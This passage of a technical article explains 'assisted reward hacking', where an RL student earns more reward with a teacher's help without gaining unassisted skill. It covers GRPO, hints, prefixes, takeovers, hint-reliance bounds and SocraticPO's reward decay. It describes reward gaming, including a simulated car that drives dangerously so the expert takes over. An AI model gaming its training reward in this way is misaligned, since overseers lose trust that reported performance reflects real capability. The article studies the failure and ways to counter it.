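# Assisted reward hacking in reinforcement learning with a teacher

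## How teachers help during reinforcement learning, and what assisted reward hacking means

Assisted reward hacking is a failure that can arise when an AI system trains by trial and error with help from something more capable. The system earns more and more reward for succeeding with help, while its ability to succeed alone stays the same or gets worse. *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term in June 2026 for language models that answer science questions with a tutor available. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already described the failure in a simulated car whose instructor could take the wheel.

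### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program according to the rewards it receives for its own behaviour. The program being trained, here called the student, follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in every situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training changes. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled token by token from the policy.

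In mathematics, programming and multiple-choice science, a simple program called the verifier can compare the final answer with a known one. It usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in *Nature*, is the best-known case of a language model that learned to reason from such rewards.

Training aims at the highest possible average reward. The usual tool is the policy gradient, which tells the training program in which direction to move the parameters:

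$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the rollout $\tau$. Training samples some rollouts, then makes each token of a rewarded rollout more probable *in the context in which the student produced it*. The context matters a good deal once a teacher adds text to it.

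A reward of 1 means little until one knows how often the student earns it anyway, so practical methods compare each reward with a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the student, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with the second model. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same problem and uses their own average as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

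$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the rollout receives that same advantage. A positive value makes the rollout more likely in future, a negative value less likely.

Suppose the student makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the student more likely to repeat what it did in the two correct attempts. If all eight attempts at a harder problem fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is also 0 and the student does not change. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Such a set of attempts is called a zero-advantage group. Eight correct attempts also form a zero-advantage group,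 but in that case the student had little left to learn from the problem.

If the student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to decide which hints are worth giving. With groups of eight, the probability is 99% for a problem the student solves half the time, 57% for one it solves one time in ten, under 8% for one in a hundred, and under 1% for one in a thousand. Training therefore stalls on the problems the student has the most to learn from.

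Sampling more attempts takes a lot of computation. A student that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of getting at least one right, and if its chance of success is effectively zero, no number of attempts is enough. Skipping the hard problems saves computation but throws away the most valuable training material. The remaining option is to raise $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by helping the student.

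### Four forms of help

The teacher may be a person, a stronger model, a stored solution or a second copy of the student. Help can come before the student's attempt, at its start, partway through, or after it fails.

The teacher can add **a hint to the prompt** before the student begins. Xia and colleagues give two examples for a student that has failed to simplify an expression. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy that the student might have found by itself. "Note that $x^2-5x+6=(x-2)(x-3)$" performs the decisive step. Either hint could turn eight failures into four successes and four failures, and GRPO would assign the same advantages in both cases, +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) grades hints by how much information they give about a reference solution, starting with none at level 0, and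 uses them only when all the rewards in a group are the same.

**A prefix** is the opening part of a solution, which the teacher supplies and the student continues. If the student gets each step of a five-step problem right one time in four, it completes all five about once in a thousand attempts. If the teacher writes the first three steps, the student succeeds one time in sixteen, and the chance that a group of eight attempts is useful rises from under 1% to about 40%. *QuestA* (2025) places partial solutions in the prompt during training and leaves them out at test time. Other methods, covered in *A Survey on Hint-Based RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) by Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), make the prefix the fixed beginning of the student's own answer.

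**Feedback after a failed attempt.** Here the student tries alone first. Liu and colleagues show an exchange in which the student must pick the most stable of four perovskites, a family of crystalline materials, from their densities and ionization potentials. The student chose C and gave its density as 6.111. The teacher pointed out that the table lists 6.07425 for C and 6.111 for A, and told the student to check the values and think again about the trend. The teacher did not name the right option. The student then chose B, and the verifier accepted the answer.

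In a **takeover**, the teacher acts in the student's place for one or more steps. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator watches a robot arm perform tasks such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard. If the arm gets stuck, the operator overrides the policy and steers the arm with a three-dimensional mouse until it is back on course. A classifier gives a reward if it detects from the camera images that the card is in the slot, regardless of whether the policy or the operator put it there. In the driving experiments of Peng and colleagues, the teacher is a program that takes over whenever its own probability of choosing the student's action is too low.

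Most of this help is temporary. Of the 116 entries that Zhang and colleagues coded for their survey, 86 use no hints after training. The other 30 keep using them, and are typically agents that look up stored skills or memories as they work. Relying on help therefore counts as a failure only if the student will have to work without it.

### The term and its relatives

Liu and colleagues consider what happens under the arrangement in the perovskite example if a correct second attempt earns as much reward as a correct first one. They worry that the student may learn a shortcut that works only in training, which is to wait for help, use the clue and still receive the full reward. The student would then succeed more often with help but not without it. They call this assisted reward hacking and counter it with reward decay, a rule that gives less reward for a correct answer the more help came before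 it. In general, assisted reward hacking is a gain in training reward through assisted success (success with the teacher's help in that attempt) without a matching gain in unassisted success.

Even very little help can raise the student's reward without improving its chemistry. The questions in these experiments have four options, and the student gets at most two attempts. A student that guesses at random is right on the first attempt a quarter of the time. If it is told only that its first guess was wrong, it can rule out that option and guess among the other three, which adds another $\tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{1}{4}$ to its chance of answering correctly. If a correct second attempt earns full reward, the student's average reward doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

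The same arithmetic covers a student with real ability. Let $p$ be its chance of solving a problem on the first attempt and $q$ its chance of solving it after feedback if the first attempt failed. With full pay for both, the average reward is

$$p + (1-p)\,q$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$, the reward is 0.84. If training raises $q$ to 0.95 while $p$ stays the same, the reward rises to 0.96. Someone watching only the reward curve would see steady progress, even though the student still solves only one problem in five by itself.

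Other researchers have described the same problem or a similar one in different terms. Xia and colleagues describe hints that act as shortcuts and learning that does not transfer to the original problem. They measure this with hint reliance, which compares the probability of a correct solution with and without the hint. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) calls it hint dependency and contrasts it with reasoning that generalises. Zhang and colleagues use the term "train-inference mismatch" and explain that a student that has practised only on hinted problems may skip the early steps of the reasoning when it is given a problem without a hint. They add that nobody has yet studied the mismatch systematically.

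*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) studies the problem in shared control, where a person or program steers together with an assistant, and calls the problem skill atrophy. It reports the student's reward with and without assistance separately, which is necessary to detect the failure. In its landing task, raising assistance above a low setting of 0.1 did not improve results with the assistant and worsened results without it.

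These names differ slightly in meaning. "Atrophy" suggests that the student once had the skill, so it doesn't fit a student that never learned to solve hard problems alone. A mismatch between training and use is a cause, and poor unassisted performance is one of its possible effects.

### How it fits the general definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking in general means that a program scores well on the reward it receives and badly on what its designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the idea its first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

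$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

One of the two reward functions normally serves as the proxy, the reward used in training, and the other represents the true goal. Their example is a household robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean, and values all three equally, but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore scores higher than cleaning only the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true goal (1 to 2).

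For a student with a teacher, the natural proxy is the reward it earns with help available, and the true goal is unassisted success. The student above, with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.8$, earns 0.84 in training. Another student, with $p=0.1$ and $q=0.95$, earns $0.1 + 0.9\times0.95 = 0.955$ but solves half as many problems alone, so the pair meets the definition.

The definition compares two reward functions in one environment, but removing the teacher seems more like changing the environment. This is not a problem when the teacher gives feedback after a failed attempt, because both rewards can be computed from the same rollout. The proxy reward is given for a correct answer on either attempt, and the true reward only for a correct answer on the first. For hints, prefixes and takeovers, the environment has to be defined so that it contains each task twice, once with the teacher and once without. The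 proxy reward is then computed on the version with the teacher, and the true reward on the version without.

Even so, assisted reward hacking does not fully fit the definition from Skalse and colleagues, which requires the true return to fall. A student whose assisted success rises from 0.84 to 0.96 while its unassisted success stays at 0.2 does not, by itself, satisfy their inequality. Yet this is the case that worried Liu and colleagues, in which the student improves with help but not without it. Their term is wider here, which is reasonable because someone who paid for the training would still lack a usable skill, even if nothing got worse.

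Hackability also does not show that hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. Assisted and unassisted success do not rank all students in the same order, so they are almost automatically hackable. Whether training moves the student towards the bad policies is an empirical question, as Skalse and colleagues say, and sometimes it does not. For example, the *QuestA* model, which was trained with partial solutions and tested without them, did better than the same model trained without them.

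The case also differs from the usual examples of reward hacking, in which the reward goes to behavior that nobody wanted. For example, a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonus items and never finishes the course, or a robot hand moves between the camera and an object so that it only appears to grasp it. In principle, designers can fix these cases with a better reward function or a more reliable verifier. A better verifier doesn't help against assisted reward hacking. Option B was the correct answer to the perovskite question, so even a perfect verifier would have rewarded it. The error is to treat that reward as evidence of what the student can do alone, and to reinforce the student as though it had done all the work.

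### Misplaced credit and waiting for help

Much of what goes wrong can happen simply because training misassigns credit for reward. The student doesn't have to hold back because it expects help, as the phrase "wait for help" suggests.

The robot experiments show this most clearly. Many methods for training robots keep a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation or action, and update it by passing reward back from later steps to earlier ones. Suppose the arm tilts the memory card and jams it, the operator takes over and seats the card, and the classifier gives a reward. The update passes some of that reward back to the moment of the jam. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a later study of human help in robot training, notes that recovery by a human can raise the estimated value of the mistakes that came before it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop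 Reinforcement Learning* warns operators not to keep giving long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates, especially early in training, and can make training unstable. The error here comes from how the update assigns reward, not from any strategy of the arm's, since the operator decided when to step in.

In the driving experiments, by contrast, the reward encourages the student to trigger the teacher's help. The simulated car earns reward for the whole trip, including the stretches the expert drives. As long as the expert drives better than the student, an action dangerous enough to trigger a takeover leads to more reward than a careful one. Peng and colleagues warn that, without a limit on takeovers, the student tends to choose dangerous actions all the time, so that the expert does the driving. The student then receives high reward in training but cannot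 finish the route alone. They describe this as the student deceiving the expert, but the behavior can arise without deception if dangerous actions reliably come before stretches of high reward.

Tutoring a language model could teach it to solve problems alone or to rely on the teacher, depending on how the method divides the reward. If the method credits the whole conversation with the final result, it rewards a failed first answer whenever the second is correct. Solving the problem on the first try then earns only $1-q$ more on average than failing first, where $q$ is the student's chance of success after feedback. A better teacher raises $q$ and so shrinks this difference, which is 0.05 when $q = 0.95$.

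Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding each attempt separately. A wrong first answer earns nothing even if the second is right, and once the method subtracts the average reward, the wrong answer becomes less likely. Their set-up therefore seems to offer no direct reward for failing on purpose. When they gave assisted answers full reward, unassisted accuracy fell. Misplaced credit could explain this drop at least as well as waiting for help could. Many of the rewarded tokens came after a teacher's comment, so the update made them more likely in a context the student will not see after training.

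One failure can lead to the other. If the value estimate for a mistake is too high, the policy learns to make that mistake more often, and the estimate stays high if the teacher rescues the policy each time. A tutored language model would keep the habit of making such mistakes after the tutor is gone, because its first prompt is the same in training and in use and doesn't show whether a teacher is available.

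## What theory says about assisted and unassisted success

Training with help can improve the wrong part of a skill even if it credits every attempt correctly. Suppose a problem takes two steps. The student has to pick the only strategy that works, which it does 1% of the time, and then carry it out, which it manages 50% of the time. Alone, the student solves the problem in 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of attempts. If a hint supplies the strategy, only the second step remains, and the student succeeds 50% of the time.

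Now suppose that training on the hinted problem raises execution from 50% to 90% and leaves the choice of strategy unchanged. Assisted success rises from 50% to 90%, and unassisted success from 0.5% to 0.9%. Both grow by a factor of 1.8, but the gain is 40 percentage points with the hint and only 0.4 without it. This is the assisted reward hacking that Liu and colleagues warn of. A group of eight unassisted attempts now contains a success 7% of the time, up from 4%, so ordinary training would still mostly stall.

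If a student chooses the right strategy with probability $s$ and carries it out with probability $c$, its success rate is $c$ with the teacher's help and $s\,c$ without it. At $s = 0.01$ and $c = 0.5$, raising $c$ by one percentage point raises unassisted success by only 0.01 points, while raising $s$ by one point raises it by 0.5 points.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the two factors separately in a number puzzle called Countdown. The player must combine given numbers into a target, for example 4, 5, 7 and 9 into 24. One solution, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, opens with "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through a particular opening is the chance of choosing it times the chance of finishing from it. Zhou and Li trained a model with three billion parameters by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no teacher. When they wrote the opening for it, the model completed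 a solution of that kind 11.3% of the time at training step 50 and 21.2% at step 275. When they did not, it produced such a solution 0.9% of the time at step 50 and 1.8% at step 275. Both rates roughly doubled, as in the example, and the rate without help stayed very low. (The figures count only solutions through the designated opening, so they understate the model's overall success.)

### Why the student does not learn the teacher's words

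When a teacher adds a hint $h$ to a problem $x$, the teacher chooses $h$ with some probability $T(h\mid x)$ that does not depend on the student's parameters $\theta$. The student then writes the rollout $\tau$. The average reward with hints is

$$J_h(\theta) = \sum_h T(h\mid x)\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau\mid x,h)\,R(\tau)$$

Only $\pi_\theta$ changes when $\theta$ changes, so the policy gradient is

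$$\nabla_\theta J_h = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The sum runs over the tokens that the student wrote, so it has no term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x)$, which would make the student more likely to produce the hint by itself. Training therefore changes what the student does after the words "try factoring", but has no direct effect on how often it tries factoring unprompted.

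Xia and colleagues follow this formula by keeping the hint in the context both when they sample rollouts and when they compute the update. A prefix needs one more precaution because it looks like the start of the student's own answer. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, mask the prefix, leaving its tokens out of the gradient, because the student would almost never have written them and updates towards very improbable text tend to make training unstable.

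In the two-step example, suppose one adjustable number controls the choice of strategy, another controls execution, and the logistic function turns each into a probability. The derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its number is then $p(1-p)$, which gives the following gradient components at $s=0.01$ and $c=0.5$.

| Training on | Pull on strategy | Pull on execution |
|---|---|---|
| The problem with the hint | 0 | $c(1-c) = 0.25$ |
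| The problem alone | $s(1-s)\,c \approx 0.005$ | $s\,c(1-c) = 0.0025$ |

The hint makes the learning signal for execution a hundred times stronger, which is why hints speed up training, but it removes the signal for strategy. Without the hint, the total signal is very small, but more of it goes to strategy than to execution.

A student may also repeat the hint in its own answer. The update counts those words as the student's, but copying them teaches it little, because the gradient on a sampled token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. If the hint makes the student 99% likely to write a word, that word gets a fiftieth of the gradient of a word the student is 50% likely to write. The update also strengthens the copied word in a context that contains the hint.

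The analysis so far gives each step its own parameter. In a language model, the same parameters produce every token in every context, so training on hinted problems can also change the student's choice of strategy as a side effect, for better or worse. This side effect is probably more useful if the successes with the hint resemble what the student might have written without it. Xia and colleagues set out to measure that resemblance.

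### Hint reliance and the transfer bound

For a rollout $\tau$ that the student wrote with the hint, Xia and colleagues define hint reliance as

$$\rho(\tau; x,h) = \log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x,h) - \log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$$

To compute it, they calculate the model's probability for the finished text twice, once with the hint in the prompt and once without. A value of 0 means the hint did not change the text's probability, and a value of 3 means the hint made the text about 20 times as likely. The average over correct hinted rollouts is $\rho_c$.

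Let $p_h$ be the student's success rate with the hint and $p$ its success rate without. Let $P_h$ and $P$ be the corresponding distributions over rollouts. Then

$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_h(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Here it compares the student's correct solutions written with the hint to those written without it. It is zero if the student writes each correct solution in the same proportion with and without the hint, and positive otherwise.

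The proof takes a few lines. The probability of any particular correct rollout is the probability of being correct at all, times the probability of that rollout among the correct ones:

$$P_h(\tau) = p_h\,P_h(\tau\mid\text{correct}),\qquad P(\tau) = p\,P(\tau\mid\text{correct})$$

Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\rho(\tau;x,h) = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + \log\frac{P_h(\tau\mid\text{correct})}{P(\tau\mid\text{correct})}$$

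Averaging over the correct hinted rollouts leaves the first term unchanged, since it is the same for all of them, and turns the second into the divergence. Because the divergence is never negative, $\rho_c \ge \log(p_h/p)$, and rearranging gives the transfer bound:

$$p \;\ge\; p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

A student that succeeds half the time with a hint must succeed at least $0.5\times e^{-0.2}$, or 41%, of the time without it if $\rho_c = 0.2$. If $\rho_c = 3$, the guaranteed minimum drops to 2.5%.

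In the two-step example the bound is exact. Suppose the student always starts by stating the right strategy with the hint, does so 1% of the time without it, and continues in the same way in both cases. Every correct rollout is then 100 times as likely with the hint, so $\rho_c = \log 100 \approx 4.6$, and the bound gives $0.5\times0.01 = 0.5\%$, which is the true unassisted success rate. After training, both are 0.9%. Reliance does not change, because training that improves only execution makes a correct solution more likely by the same factor with and without the hint.

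### How much the bound establishes

The bound relates a student's assisted and unassisted success rates at a single point in training. It doesn't predict how an update will change them, although Xia and colleagues present it as a result about transfer. A student with $p_h=0.5$ and $\rho_c=0.2$ might have $p_h=0.9$ and $\rho_c=3$ after more training with hints. The guaranteed minimum for unassisted success would then drop from 41% to 4.5%, and the earlier measurement doesn't rule out a fall in the actual rate.

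A result about training would need a different quantity, the dot product of the gradients of unassisted success $J$ and assisted success $J_h$. If an update moves the parameters by $\eta\,\nabla J_h$, with $\eta$ small, unassisted success changes by about $\eta\,\nabla J\cdot\nabla J_h$. That step therefore also improves unassisted success if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In the two-step example the dot product is 0.000625, while the corresponding figure for the gain in assisted success is 0.0625, the same factor of a hundred as before. Low reliance plausibly goes with well-aligned gradients, since the student is then practising text that it might have written anyway, but Xia and colleagues do not prove this.

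There is also something odd about using the bound to compare hints. For a given problem and a given student, unassisted success $p$ is a single number, whichever hint the teacher gives. Substituting the identity into the right-hand side of the bound gives

$$p_h\,e^{-\rho_c} = p\,e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The hint with the best guarantee is therefore the one whose correct solutions look most like those the student already finds alone. Such a hint has not made the student better at the unhinted problem, though it may be sensible for a teacher to prefer it. Xia and colleagues use reliance to train a second model to write hints. Because a hint that did nothing would get a perfect reliance score, they multiply the score by a term that rewards hints for producing a mixture of successes and failures.

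The bound is informative mainly on problems the student could have solved without the teacher, because on problems that need a hint, reliance cannot be small unless the hint barely helps. The student with $p_h=0.5$ and $\rho_c=0.2$ succeeds on at least 41% of its unaided attempts, so eight attempts would all fail less than 2% of the time. Xia and colleagues give hints only after all the attempts in a group have failed, so this student would rarely receive one. If the true unassisted success rate is 1% and a hint raises it to 50%, reliance must be at least $\log 50$, or 3.9.

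High reliance also doesn't show that the student would fail alone. Since a language model gives every possible text some probability, unassisted success equals $p_h$ times the average of $e^{-\rho}$ over correct hinted rollouts. The bound replaces this average with $e^{-\rho_c}$, which can be far smaller. If half of the correct rollouts have a reliance of 0 and the other half have a reliance of 10, the mean is 5, so with $p_h=0.5$ the bound guarantees only 0.3%. The true unassisted rate is 25%, because half of the correct rollouts are just as likely without the hint.

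Wording alone can have a similar effect. Xia and colleagues found that introducing the hint with "Here is a hint to help you:" raised reliance, because the student wrote phrases such as "Given the hint", which it would hardly ever write otherwise. A phrase that has a probability of one half with the hint and one in a million without it adds 13 to the rollout's reliance and divides the guarantee by 500,000, even if the mathematics that follows is identical. They now attach the hint with no introduction.

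The quantity used in training departs further from the theorem. Each rollout's reliance is divided by its length before averaging, so that long solutions don't look worse merely because they accumulate reliance over more tokens. But the bound depends on the total. A reliance of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, and at $p_h=0.5$ the bound then guarantees only about 0.3% unassisted success. At the same rate, it guarantees 30% over 50 tokens and practically nothing over 5,000.

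The reward for the hint-writing model contains the factor $e^{-\hat\rho_c/T}$, where $\hat\rho_c$ is the reliance per token and $T$ is 0.3. At a reliance of 0.01 per token, the factor is 0.97 at any of those lengths, close to its maximum of 1. The theorem provides no guarantee for the per-token score, though the score may still rank hints well, which experiments can test.

### Reaching a good state without the teacher

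*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful account. Its method, privileged on-policy exploration, gives the student the opening of a stored solution as guidance and trains it on the same hard problems with and without that guidance. The method never trains the student to imitate the guidance, so the paper needs to explain how the student learns to solve the problems without it.

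They picture an attempt as a path through a series of states. A state is good if the student can get from it to the right answer often enough to learn. A student working alone on a hard problem does not know how to finish from a good state, and it has no evidence that the state is good until it has done so. Guidance puts the student in a good state, and training then teaches it to finish from there. To solve the problem alone, the student then only has to reach a good state by itself. When it does, it will probably succeed, and the reward will reinforce the steps that led to that state.

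The strength of this argument depends on which step was holding the student back. Suppose a student chooses the right strategy 1% of the time and carries it out correctly 1% of the time, so that alone it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If guided training raises execution to 90% without changing how often the student chooses the right strategy, it succeeds once in 111 attempts, and unassisted training then pushes it toward that strategy 90 times as strongly. If execution was already at 50%, as in the original example, the push becomes only 1.8 times as strong. In either case, a group of eight unassisted attempts includes the right strategy only 8% of the time, because better execution doesn't make the student choose it more often.

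The account also needs a reason why the student should reach good states more often, and Qu and colleagues point to two abilities of current language models. They assume that the student follows instructions well enough to build on an opening it would not have written itself, and that it revisits earlier steps as it reasons, checking them or starting again. A guided attempt that backtracks can pass through states close to the original problem. If it succeeds, it teaches the student to continue from states it could plausibly reach alone.

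Qu and colleagues treat a state as the model's internal representation, and assume that guided and unguided attempts with different wording can produce similar representations. Using the exact text so far as the state would not work, because guided text always contains the guidance.

One experiment tested the role of revisiting by changing the instruction. The usual instruction told the student to study the partial solution and complete it. The modified one forbade the student to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any part of the guidance. Training with the modified instruction gave better results on guided problems and worse results on unguided ones. In one problem examined closely, the student trained with the usual instruction used ideas from the guidance when it worked alone, while the student trained with the modified instruction mostly did not.

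This fits their account well and shows that changing the instruction can raise assisted success while lowering unassisted success. It does not isolate the mechanism. When a student reworks part of the guidance, it writes those steps itself, so the update trains them directly. The modified instruction removes that practice along with any overlap between internal states, and nobody measured those states.

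Zhou and Li give a reason to be cautious about the claim that the student "need only" reach a good state. In their Countdown model, 28 openings that led to solutions at step 50 never appeared in 320 unassisted attempts at each puzzle at step 275. When the researchers supplied these openings, the model finished correctly 53% of the time, about as often as before, so it could still finish from them even though it no longer produced them. They attribute the loss of these openings to the training updates, which strengthen whatever the student samples often and give rare choices hardly any signal.

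That model had no teacher, and it could solve many of the puzzles another way, so it lost little by neglecting these openings. A student with no other route would have more to gain from finding such an opening. But the model also failed to solve 33 puzzles at step 275 that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each. Even if a student can finish from a good state, training evidently may not lead it to one.

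Qu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they note that their method may break assumptions behind earlier theorems, such as the assumption that training on one problem does not interfere with progress on another. They also expect that guidance may not be enough if the student lacks the knowledge a problem requires, in which case it might have to learn from the solution directly. *PIVOT* (2026) reports consistent results on a puzzle called Survo, with accuracy below 1% when the teacher's prefixes served only as context and 59% when training supervised the prefixes themselves.

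### Guarantees for prefixes and the effect of shared parameters

Setlur, who also worked on POPE, and colleagues prove a result about training on prefixed problems together with the original ones. Their objective adds up the rewards on both. They assume that the stored solutions are correct and that some policy within the model's capacity would reproduce them with certainty. Under these assumptions, any student that maximizes the combined objective also does as well as possible on the original problems alone. This is because the policy that reproduces the stored solutions earns full reward on both parts, so a student that falls short on either part can't reach the maximum of the sum.

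The result depends on keeping the original problems in the objective. If training used only prefixed problems, the two-step student with perfect execution and a 1% chance of choosing the right strategy would already earn the maximum reward while solving only 1% of problems alone. The theorem also describes the end of training. A student that solves 90% of problems with help and 0.9% without it has not reached the maximum, and assisted reward hacking occurs when students stop at points like this.

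A second theorem gives a rate. Let $\mu$ be the policy that reproduces the stored solutions, $\pi_0$ the student before training, $T$ the number of updates and $N$ the number of completions sampled for each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained student's average reward on the original problems falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}$$

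where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate functions for estimating future reward. The divergence in the first term grows slowly. If the stored solutions came from sampling the untrained student up to $R$ times per problem, it is of the order of $\log R$, which is about 7 for a thousand attempts. The theorem covers an idealised algorithm that fits such an estimate at every update, and the experiments used a simpler one.

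To see where the advantage comes from, suppose a problem requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the student guesses. Alone, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a prefix supplies the first 19 choices, it succeeds half the time and soon learns the last one. With 18 supplied, it again has only one unfamiliar choice to make, and so on back to the beginning. By the time the prefix is gone, the student makes every choice itself. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution under ordinary training, but only polynomially under their method. Working backward succeeds in this example because the student has a good chance of guessing each choice. If it made the correct opening choice only 1% of the time, removing the last of the prefix would bring back the difficulty of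 finding that choice, even though every later choice had become easy.

They also found an effect that their theorems do not explain. When they trained only on prefixed problems, success on the same problems without a prefix also rose, though more slowly if all the prefixes were very long. They point out that a student with separate parameters for each state, as in the two-step calculation above, could not improve in this way.

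To see what was being shared, Setlur and colleagues trained the student on prefixes of a single problem and counted mentions of particular theorems. More than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the student used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. During training, the student used that theorem less and turned to Dirichlet's theorem, which had at first appeared in under 2% of its continuations. The openings of its unprefixed answers changed correspondingly, although it was never trained on them. They conclude that transfer involves more than attaching a learned ending to a new beginning, because the beginning changes too. They compared theorem use this closely on only two problems.

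The same side effect may not extend to new problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, with a hint that supplied the physical set-up, the modelling needed before any algebra. This is close to the two-step example, with the set-up as the strategy. With the hint in the prompt, the model's score on claims about the set-up rose from 55% to 92% during training. On 87 hard problems kept out of training, its accuracy was one percentage point above that of the same model trained without hints (95% interval −1 to +3). When the hint was a teacher's full derivation, accuracy was five points below that of the model trained without hints.

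Reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model itself had sampled a correct answer to it. Yang ran each form of help once, for at most sixty updates, and the test could have missed a gain smaller than about a third of what ordinary training achieved.

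## Experiments on paying less for assisted answers

One response to assisted reward hacking is to keep the teacher but reduce the student's reward for assisted answers. SocraticPO, the method for which Liu and colleagues coined the term, gives full reward only for answers that the student finds alone. They compared this rule with one that gives full reward for every correct answer. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether assisted reward hacking happens in language models.

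### How SocraticPO sets the reward

As in the perovskite example, the student first tries alone, and the teacher comments only if that attempt fails. The teacher is told to point out the main issue and suggest a next step without solving the whole problem. The program adds the failed answer and the comment to the conversation, and the student tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Each attempt earns a reward of its own. If $y^{(k)}$ is the student's $k$-th attempt, $c^{(k)}$ the conversation before it and $r^{(k)}$ its reward, the update is

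$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_k r^{(k)} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(k)}_t \mid c^{(k)}, y^{(k)}_{<t}\big)$$

A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct first answer earns 1. A correct answer on a later attempt earns $\mu_{k-1}$, the average reward over all earlier attempts in the same training batch.

In an example batch of 100 problems with one rollout each, the student solves 60 alone, 30 of the remaining 40 after one comment, and 5 of the last 10 after two. The average reward in the first round is 60/100, so each of the 30 correct answers in the second round receives 0.6. These answers add 18 to the total reward and the round adds 40 attempts, so the average becomes 78/140, or 0.557, which is the reward for each of the last five correct answers. The final average over all 150 attempts is 0.539, and subtracting it from each reward gives the centred advantage. The table shows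 each reward, with its centred advantage in brackets, under SocraticPO's rule, a rule that gives every correct answer full reward, and a fixed rule that multiplies the reward by 0.8 for each comment.

| Attempt | Number | Full pay | Factor of 0.8 | SocraticPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no help | 60 | 1 (+0.37) | 1 (+0.42) | 1 (+0.46) |
| Correct after one comment | 30 | 1 (+0.37) | 0.8 (+0.22) | 0.6 (+0.06) |
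| Correct after two comments | 5 | 1 (+0.37) | 0.64 (+0.06) | 0.557 (+0.02) |
| Wrong | 55 | 0 (−0.63) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.54) |

Liu and colleagues prove three properties of the rule. A correct answer never has a negative advantage, however much help came before it. The reason is that later attempts earn at most the average so far, so the average can only fall or stay level from round to round. Correct answers from earlier rounds also have larger advantages than those from later rounds. Finally, the advantage of an assisted answer approaches zero when nearly every student attempt in its round succeeds. In the last round $t$, with $m_t$ attempts of which a share $p_t$ succeed, and $N_{t-1}$ attempts before it, the centred advantage of a correct answer is

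$$\frac{\mu_{t-1}\, m_t\,(1-p_t)}{N_{t-1}+m_t}$$

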